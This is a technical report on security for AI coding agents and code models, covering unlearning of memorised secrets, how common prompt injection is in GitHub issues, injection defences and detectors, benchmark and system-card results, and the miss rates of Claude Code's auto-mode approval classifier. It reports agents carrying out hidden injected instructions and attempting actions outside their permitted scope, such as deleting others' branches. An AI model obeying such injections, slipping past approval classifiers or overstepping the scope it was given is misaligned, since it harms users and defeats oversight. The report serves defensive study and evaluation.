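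For each of five models, Chu and colleagues randomly chose 32 samples with heavily memorised secrets and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the share of the secrets' tokens each model predicted correctly, the cutoff below which the team considered a secret forgotten, and how much of the model's HumanEval score remained.

| Model | Secret tokens predicted | Cutoff | HumanEval score kept |
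|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 99.74% → 18.69% | 45.57% | 102.10% |
| CodeParrot | 99.69% → 15.22% | 46.34% | 88.96% |
| CodeGen-350M-Mono | 99.25% → 45.13% | 48.79% | 96.78% |
| CodeGen-2B-Mono | 99.89% → 31.66% | 53.61% | 94.82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.26% → 8.49% | 40.99% | 99.99% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, memorisation fell by an average of 93.89% across this and three stricter measures. Simply reversing the training on whole samples reduced it by 83.55% and left the model with only 71.44% of its HumanEval score.

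The cutoff is again the average score on unseen code, which is too lenient for secrets. CodeGen-350M-Mono passed although it still predicted 45% of the tokens. A model that had never seen a random key should predict far fewer of its tokens, and an attacker who can predict nearly half of a key has less to guess.

CodeEraser took about 47 seconds to unlearn each sample on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, or about 25 minutes for 32 samples. Memory use peaked at around 200 gigabytes across four processors. Chu and colleagues compare this with 900 to 1,800 days of processor time for retraining a model without the data. The gap is very large, but the comparison is rough because the retraining figure comes from earlier research on other language models.

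The method is less suitable for cleaning up a whole dataset. When the team erased secrets from CodeParrot, its programming ability held up well with up to 128 samples at a time but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. The team's scan had flagged more than 360,000 samples for each of the two small models. The method also requires knowing what to erase, so any secret the scanner misses stays in the model.

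#### Whether erased data can return

Chu and colleagues did not test whether the secrets came back after further training, but research on general language models suggests they could. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, describes an experiment in which models recovered supposedly erased information after a small amount of fine-tuning on related but harmless data. In a 2024 study cited in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the erased facts and tested it on others, so it could not simply have learned the answers again. Recovery rates exceeded 88%.

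It isn't clear how far this applies to a random key, which has no related facts that could help recover it. But a company that publishes its model's files can't control how others fine-tune them, so it faces a greater risk of recovery than one that only rents out access. Recovery tests can also overstate what a model has retained. The review mentions one technique so powerful that it could make a model produce information it had never seen.

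Unlearning can also leave indirect leaks. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested three older unlearning methods on three code models and reports that they cut direct leaks by up to 72%, while the models kept over 95% of their functional accuracy. But after unlearning, a larger share of the remaining leakage was indirect, through associations the models had learned around the erased data.

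### Blocking matches in the output

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it but does not change what the model has memorized. It compares passages of the generated code with an index of known code and blocks or flags any that match. GitHub Copilot, for example, has offered a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code.

Such a filter needs a minimum length for a match, or it would block every common loop. Many passwords and keys are shorter than any practical minimum, so they can pass even if the index contains them. A secret scanner could check the output for recognisable keys, but it would miss the same kinds of secrets as a scanner for training data. To protect private code, the company running the filter would also have to keep a searchable copy of that code, or at least fingerprints of it.

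Comparing text can also miss near copies, because renaming variables or rearranging statements changes the text without changing what the program does. Meeus and colleagues found that, for their largest model, a text comparison would miss 92.2% of the functions that their behaviour test flagged as memorised logic, because they fell below the usual cutoff for near-identical text. Of the functions that the text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original.

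This was an audit of models, so it doesn't measure how often a commercial filter fails. A product could use a looser cutoff, which would catch more but also raise more false alarms. In one test on Python functions, text measures with a 1% false positive rate caught 26% to 29% of the functions that behaved like the original. The best language-model judge caught 68% at the same rate. Only about 2% of the functions in this test behaved like the original, so about four in ten of the judge's alarms would be false. The researchers also gave the judge the right original to compare with each function, whereas a filter would first have to find it among millions.

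### Learning from customers' code

Customers' private code is attractive training material. Catal and colleagues cite a GitHub report that over 80% of contributions on GitHub go to private projects, which most code models are not trained on. Meeus and colleagues say that model developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions. How much a model memorises from such data depends heavily on how the developer uses it.

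In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to score answers as users would. The code model then writes code and learns from the scores. It never has to imitate the users' examples, and a single score carries very little information about them. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with fine-tuning the code model directly on the same examples, and with direct preference learning, which skips the reward model and trains the code model on the users' preferred answers.

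The study used artificial Python programs instead of real customers' code. Some included invented file paths containing people's names as stand-ins for personal details. The main tests used Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The tests of direct preference learning used two Gemma models.

| How the developer used the data | Program examples memorised | Invented file paths reproduced |
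|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Using the data only to train a reward model was much safer than fine-tuning on it. The comparison with direct preference learning is less certain, because it involved different models. Reinforcement learning also uses prompts, which may come from customers too. Gemini Nano-1 memorised fewer than 0.5% of these prompts, even after 70 passes. In further tests with the larger Gemini Pro, the rate stayed below 1%.

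Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove what a model has already memorised. After fine-tuning on the programs, Gemini Nano-1 had memorised 319 of them, and between 43% and 47% of those remained memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. The paper's summary says that most such examples survive, but these figures are slightly under half. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced the invented file paths in 54.8% of cases. That rate didn't change when the training most strongly kept the model close to its earlier behaviour, but it fell to 12.6% when this constraint was weakest.

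A customer can sign a contract that forbids the vendor to train on the customer's code. A model can't memorise code it never receives, so the protection is complete if the vendor complies. This follows from logic, but no experiment on models can establish whether a vendor complies. An outside audit of the vendor's data records would be better evidence.

A suspicious customer could put a canary, an invented string, into its private code and later check whether the vendor's new model produces it. If it did, that would be strong evidence of a breach. A negative result would mean little, because models rarely reproduce something that appears only once in their training data. The contract also can't protect code that an employee pastes into a personal account with different terms, or that someone has already published.

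### Replacing exposed keys

The owner of an exposed key can cancel it and issue a new one. The model may still reproduce the old key, but that key no longer works. Like the contract, this protection doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. It also stops anyone who found the key without using a model. Deleting the key from the project is not enough, because copies may already be in several training datasets.

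In a survey of 109 developers cited by Rabin and colleagues, 30.3% reported having encountered leaked secrets. Owners can't replace a key if they don't know it has leaked, but a developer who scans a training dataset could warn the owners of any keys it contains. Rabin and colleagues alerted the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the OLMo models, and the institute said it would plan measures for later releases.

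Keys have to be replaced again whenever a new one leaks, for example if a hijacked agent steals it or a programmer accepts generated code that contains it. Replacement also works only for things that can change, so it can't protect a person's name or medical history, or an algorithm that a competitor has already read.

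## Training models to resist prompt injection and detecting it in what they read

A coding agent that fixes a reported bug has to read the bug report, the comments under it, the project's documentation and the code. Many agents also read a rule file, where a project keeps standing instructions such as which testing tool to use. All of this reaches the model through the same channel as the user's request, and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

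The model can't ignore every instruction outside the user's message. The rule file is meant to give instructions, and an agent asked to fix a reported bug has to rely on the report. But anyone with a GitHub account can file a report, called an issue, and the agents that sort new issues often hold credentials that let them change the project.

### How much text on GitHub targets agents

Nakibly and Babo (2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*) measured how often people write hidden text for coding agents. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display to human readers but passes on to agents. Two language models narrowed the results. The researchers then discarded text that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They confirmed 2,281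 hidden texts aimed at AI, about 16 per million items searched.

| Purpose | Texts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | A note that one agent has claimed a task |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | A notice that only a person may fill in part of a form |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An attempt to obtain the agent's credentials |

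Attacks were therefore very rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but they were carefully aimed. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself runs, usually one that sorts issues, and 19 targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied how it worked. The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a well-known project whose agent reads strangers' issues.

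The count is also a lower limit, because it leaves out visible text, program code and rule files. A separate search of the front-page documentation of two million popular projects found attacks in only four, two of which were renamed copies of the others. The low number makes sense, because a project's maintainers write its documentation and would be attacking their own users.

Hidden text aimed at AI more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. Most of the growth came from projects coordinating their own agents, while attacks showed no clear trend. Training models to distrust all hidden text would harm those projects.

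### Teaching a model whose instructions count

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes training the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, then the user's, then any in the text it reads through a tool. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. If the user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to write a poem, the model should write the summary.

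Developers can also train a model on pairs of answers to the same input, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction. The model learns to favour the first over the second. SecAlign++, a published defence of this kind, needs no extra program at run time, but only someone who can train the model can apply it.

Either kind of training makes the model tend to resist injected instructions, but nothing enforces this. The model still reads the injected instruction and has to recognise that it comes from a low-ranking source. Rule files make this harder because the agent reads them through the same tools as untrusted files, but they contain legitimate instructions for it.

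### Marking untrusted text

A company that can't retrain a model can change the prompt. It can put markers around untrusted text, repeat the user's request after that text, or warn the model not to obey it. A technique called spotlighting alters the untrusted text itself to mark its source throughout, for example by putting a special character between words.

*pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine such defences on pi, an open-source coding agent, running on a model the paper doesn't name. It uses the nine most successful combinations of attack and file type from an earlier screening, tries 35 harmful tasks with each, and pairs every defended run with an undefended run of the same attack. Of 2,835 planned pairs, 2,832 finished, giving each defence 314 or 315.

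| Defence | Usual form | Successful attacks, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot warning | Examples of injections to ignore | 19 → 1 |
| Instruction hierarchy | A written ranking of sources | 19 → 1 |
| Spotlighting | A sign of origin throughout the text | 19 → 3 |
| Self-reminder | A reminder to act responsibly | 18 → 4 |
| Instructional | A warning about hidden instructions | 19 → 6 |
| Delimiters | Fixed markers around the text | 19 → 6 |
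| Retokenisation | Words split into different tokens | 19 → 7 |
| Sandwich | The user's request repeated at the end | 19 → 10 |
| Random enclosure | Random characters around the text | 19 → 10 |

These counts follow from the published percentages. Across all pairs, the attack success rate fell from 6.00% to 1.69%, a relative reduction of 71.8%. The paper's total row gives 2,817 pairs, but its other rows add up to 2,832, and only 2,832 is consistent with the published rates.

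The baseline figures are almost identical because each defence faced the same 315 attacks. Only 19 of these worked on the undefended agent, so the comparison rests on less data than it appears to. The difference between letting one attack through and letting ten through is probably real, but the difference between one and three or four could easily be chance.

Choosing the most successful combinations may also exaggerate the benefit. If the baseline runs came from the screening, some attacks succeeded by luck and would have failed more often when repeated, even without a defence. Repeating the undefended runs would have measured this effect. The attacks were fixed, and Ying and colleagues do not report how well the defended agent did its ordinary work.

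### Detecting injections and cleaning them out

Detectors check text before the model reads it and block whatever looks like an injection. Cleaners try to remove only the harmful part, so the agent can still use the rest.

When attacks are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the real attacks it finds. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 143,000 false alarms over the 142.7 million items that Nakibly and Babo searched, to find at most 43 real attacks. Among the items left for manual review, their stronger language model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It had put the other 11 real attacks in a harmless category. In a separate trial of keyword matching, 116 of 123 matches were false. Some were coincidences of wording, and others were security discussions that quoted attacks.

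Simple rules can also miss most injections. Ying and colleagues tested three on 315 files with injections and 315 without. A search for known phrases caught none of the injections, a check for repetitive text caught 17.78%, and a check that flagged anything longer than 2,000 characters caught 11.11%. The length check caught exactly 35 files, the number in one of the nine combinations, so it probably detected a single attack that adds a lot of text. None of the rules raised a false alarm, but the length check would flag many ordinary source files.

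#### Eight defences on the same code task

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested more sophisticated detectors and cleaners, along with SecAlign++, on 13 sets of tasks, one of which was code completion. The table gives the code completion score on clean inputs, where 1 is perfect, and the attack success rate in two fixed tests. The plain attack inserted only the harmful request, and the combined attack added several well-known tricks.

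| Defence | Type | Score on clean code | Plain attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | 32% | 49% |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 0.22 | 6% | 11% |
| PISanitizer | Cleaner | 0.62 | 7% | 2% |
| DataFilter | Cleaner | 0.21 | 7% | 4% |
| PromptArmor | Cleaner | 0.61 | 30% | 48% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 0.33 | 9% | 1% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 0.60 | 30% | 38% |
| AttentionTracker | Detector | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
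| PIGuard | Detector | 0.50 | 18% | 25% |

Most of the defences that stopped attacks also made the model much less useful. AttentionTracker stopped every attack, but it blocked so much harmless code that the model's usefulness score fell by nearly three quarters. The score fell almost as much with SecAlign++, though part of that drop may come from the model it was built on, since the published versions use Llama and the undefended model was Qwen3-4B. Few attacks succeeded against PISanitizer, and it did not reduce the model's usefulness.

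Defences that do well on fixed tests have failed adaptive ones. Across all 13 sets, the attack success rate against PISanitizer rose from 4% in the combined test to 86% in an adaptive test, while the rate against SecAlign++, a trained model, rose from 7% to 21%. SecAlign++ resisted the adaptive attacks much better than PISanitizer but lost much more ordinary performance.

Some attacks contain no instruction for a defence to detect. An attacker can plant a false answer in the documents a model reads, and the model can then repeat it while doing what the user asked. Geng and colleagues tested this on factual questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 58% with SecAlign++ and 67% with PISanitizer. The equivalent for a coding agent would be documentation that recommends an insecure setting, which a model could rely on even if it obeys only its user.

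#### CodeSentinel

General detectors treat code as ordinary prose. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner that uses the program's structure instead. It parses the code into a syntax tree and picks out the fragments an attacker could most easily misuse, namely comments, text strings, names, and blocks that stand out but have little connection with the rest of the program. Each fragment goes through up to three layers of checks, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and stops at the first one that flags it.

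1. Look for suspicious form, such as known injection phrases, invisible characters or odd punctuation. For possible decoy code, multiply how much it stands out by how disconnected it is: salience × (1 − reachability), with both measured from 0 to 1. A block with a salience of 0.9 and a reachability of 0.1 scores 0.81.
2. Look for improbable wording. A small local language model gives each token a surprise value, −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to that token. CodeSentinel averages only the highest values in the fragment and compares the result with clean fragments of the same type. It also checks for short bursts and sudden jumps in surprise.
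3. Look for undue influence. CodeSentinel replaces the fragment with something neutral and measures how much the local model's prediction changes. To save time, it does this only for a limited number of fragments whose probability depends strongly on the surrounding code.

The second layer averages only the highest surprise values so that harmless text in a long comment can't hide a short injection. Suppose eight of a comment's ten tokens have a surprise of 1 and the other two have a surprise of 9. The ordinary average is 2.6, but the average of the top two is 9. If the top-two average for clean comments has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, this comment is five standard deviations above the mean.

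The third layer is for natural-looking text that the second would miss. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a model asked to check some code calls it safe with a probability of 90%, but only 20% after CodeSentinel replaces one variable name. The divergence is about 0.40, which is suspiciously large for a change to a single name.

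CodeSentinel removes or neutralises the flagged fragments in the copy that the main model reads, without changing the project's files. It gets all its scores from the local model, so it also works when the main model is rented.

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on six families of attack. Its average F1 score for finding the harmful fragments was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for CodeGarrison, a detector that learns from examples of poisoned code. KillBadCode scored only 0.30, but it was designed to combine evidence from a whole training dataset, and a single file contains very little. CodeSentinel's scores ranged from 0.90 down to 0.66 for attacks that mislead a model's reasoning about whether code is safe.

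| Main model | Attack success rate, without → with CodeSentinel |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11% → 7.72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% → 5.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.14% → 8.28% |

The cleaner stopped about two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks, or slightly more. It also damaged some clean code, which lowered the share of problems solved on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, by 6.23 percentage points. If attacks are nearly as rare as the GitHub study suggests, nearly every user would have that loss in accuracy on code that was never dangerous. CodeSentinel makes more sense for an agent that reads code from strangers than for one that works on a company's own files.

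#### Stripping hidden comments

A much cruder cleaner deletes every HTML comment from an issue before the agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo tested this by replaying their 43 attacks against five models, with simulated tools that recorded what each model tried to do. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out at least part of eight attacks (19%) with the HTML comments left in, and none after they were deleted.

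The other four models, GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models, never obeyed an attack. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16, so the attacker could still stop them from completing the task. Stripping the comments cut these refusals to six for Opus and four for Sonnet.

The filter doesn't stop injections in visible text, and it also deletes the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members wrote. They did not test that version.

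### What CodeIPI scores

Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI* is a benchmark specifically for coding agents. It has 45 small bug-fixing tasks, 35 of which contain an injection in the bug report, a code comment, the documentation or a configuration file. The injections are meant to make the agent leak data, run a command or leave a lasting change. The other ten tasks contain no injection and are included to reveal agents that refuse harmless work.

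The scoring relies mostly on observable traces rather than a judge's opinion. The testers plant canary strings as fake secrets and check whether the agent reveals them. They also look for a unique marker in the commands it runs and compare fingerprints of the project's files before and after each run. An agent passes an injected task only if it both resists the attack and fixes the bug. The April 2026 results below come from agents whose prompts included a warning about injections.

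| Model | Injections resisted | Bugs fixed | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% |

GPT-4o mini's results show why the benchmark scores both injection resistance and bug fixing. The model resisted as many injections as GPT-4o but fixed far fewer bugs, so it may have resisted some injections only because it didn't get far enough in the task to do harm.

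The newer Claude and GPT models did better than their predecessors, but the sample is small. GPT-4.1's resistance rate of 97.1% means that one of 35 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. Five days after publishing these results, the maintainers corrected the test for leaked data, which had overlooked secrets in the output of the agent's tools. The resistance rates may therefore be too high. All five models are well behind those in use by late 2026.

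### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish larger tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, both from November 2026, so the rates below describe their predecessors. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 card, also reports improved resistance to injections in outside material.

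In coding, Claude Fable 5 had an attack success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to an agency's summary of Fable 5's June 2026 card (Digital Applied, 2026). The attacks were adaptive, with 200 attempts per scenario. It is unclear from the headline figure which safeguards were on, or whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

If 0.41% of attempts on Fable 5 succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries has a 56% chance of at least one success. For Opus 4.8, the chance would be over 98%. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is very hard to hijack. Independence is rarely realistic, so the risk under the first reading could be much lower than 56%, but a developer couldn't rely on the model alone without knowing which reading is right. Checks on the agent's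 actions and enforced limits on what it can reach are meant for the injections that succeed.

Injections have clearly become less successful since the earlier cards, though not with every release. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists them better than Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card, Mythos 5, which shares its results with Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on coding, so Mythos Preview probably did better still.

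The largest reported drop in attack success is in computer use, where an agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview, both with extended thinking. These results suggest that the improvement isn't limited to one kind of task, though they don't measure coding.

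### Why published rates differ so widely

How well a model resists prompt injection can depend heavily on how the attack reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes robustness scores for Sol of 1.000 on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and 0.910 on function calls, which let it use a program. If the second score is the share of attacks resisted, 9% succeeded. For a company that lets Sol run commands on a command line, the function-call score is more relevant than the failure rate on direct attacks.

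Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model itself. In a browser test in the Mythos Preview card, attacks against Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41% of the time without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The lower rate applies only to products that include those safeguards, and a company that connects its own agent directly to the model may not get them.

Testers also count different things as success. Geng and colleagues report that attacks on question answering succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, far above the rates in recent system cards. Their attacks tried to insert an advertisement, a phishing link or a false error message into an answer, and a language model judged whether they had worked. Inserting such content is easier than making an agent run a harmful command. Ying and colleagues counted only attacks that fully achieved their aim, whereas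 Nakibly and Babo also counted partial obedience, but only if the model did not take the same action without the hidden text. CodeIPI counts a revealed secret as a leak even though its sandbox blocks all network connections, so the secret never reaches anyone.

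## Approving an agent's actions by hand or by classifier

Training doesn't make a model resist every injection, and a coding agent can also do damage with no attacker involved, for instance by deleting a colleague's files. Coding agents therefore commonly stop before a risky action and show the user an approval prompt that describes the action and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

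### How people use approval prompts

A permission prompt protects only users who read it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. The gap suggests users think harder about plans, but it doesn't prove they approve commands carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a plan gives a user more to disagree with.

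By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

OpenAI's staff behaved similarly. The company reports in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that a sizable minority of internal users let its agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". One person had given standing approval to a command that starts a second agent with no restrictions.

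### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's official documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, gives the order of decisions.

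1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder. Edits to a few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier.
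3. Everything else gets a fast first check. The classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. If the first check flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before it answers. This slower check makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, pause auto mode and bring back the approval prompts.

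The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's rule file and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool output, which might contain an injection. A separate program scans the tool output and warns the agent about suspicious text.

If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4812, this restriction prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent took the number from a list of the user's jobs or guessed it.

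The default rules block actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying software to customers and overwriting a project's shared history. A user can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but the classifier may stop enforcing them after Claude Code condenses a long session. A written rule that forbids the action would still apply.

### What the first results can support

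Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports tests on three sets of actions: those from its employees' ordinary work, real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for, and artificial attempts to steal data.

| Test set | Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
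| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the misses. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because frequent blocks would have made long tasks impractical.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, and also the least precise. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. A true miss rate m is reasonably compatible with that result if 9 lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number of misses:

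|9 − 52m| ≤ 1.96 × √(52m(1 − m)).

If m is 9.4%, the expected number is 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so 9 is just inside the limit. If m is 29.7%, the expected number is 15.4 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so 9 is again just inside the limit. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases Anthropic collected include only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which adds another uncertainty.

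In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off approval prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

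### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Perhaps few people read approval prompts that carefully. For the August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

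The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

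People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who worked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

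The experiment has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it to evaluate its own product. The testers had no project or customers of their own at stake, so they might have paid more attention to a command aimed at their own database. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly everything. It also doesn't compare false alarms.

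Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would stop about 54%, far below 89%. The result is convincing for obviously dangerous commands and ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about ambiguous commands or expert reviewers.

In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

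Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because the percentages depend on which sessions were flagged.

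### Tests with deliberate attacks

The planted commands were dangerous but not disguised. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the code is public. Apollo then retested the classifier with other attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

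The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their new miss rate would be about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. But Apollo's retest used a fixed set of attacks rather than adapting them to the new version.

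Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex, which has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally confines the agent to a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of injected action.

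Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model and setting. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios.

| Agent and model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with the same models | No checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | No checks | 19.03% |

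Auto mode's classifier contributed little to the excellent Claude result, because the three models resisted all but about two of 2,160 attempts even without any checks. The Codex figures are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, since Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks by 69%.

The comparison between the companies is less reliable. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to any of the models in the table. It used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

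The 720 failed attacks are also weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be, because they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If about 4% of possible scenarios could defeat auto mode, a random set of 72 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Later in August, an outside researcher reported attacks on auto mode that succeeded in most of a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

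### Why an independent test found far more misses

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from a test with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 routine but ambiguous requests to delete old branches (separate lines of work in a project), cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each simulated system contained items the user was entitled to change and very similar ones that belonged to someone else or to another part of the system. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them were outside the permitted scope.

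| Actions | Out of scope | Allowed anyway | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

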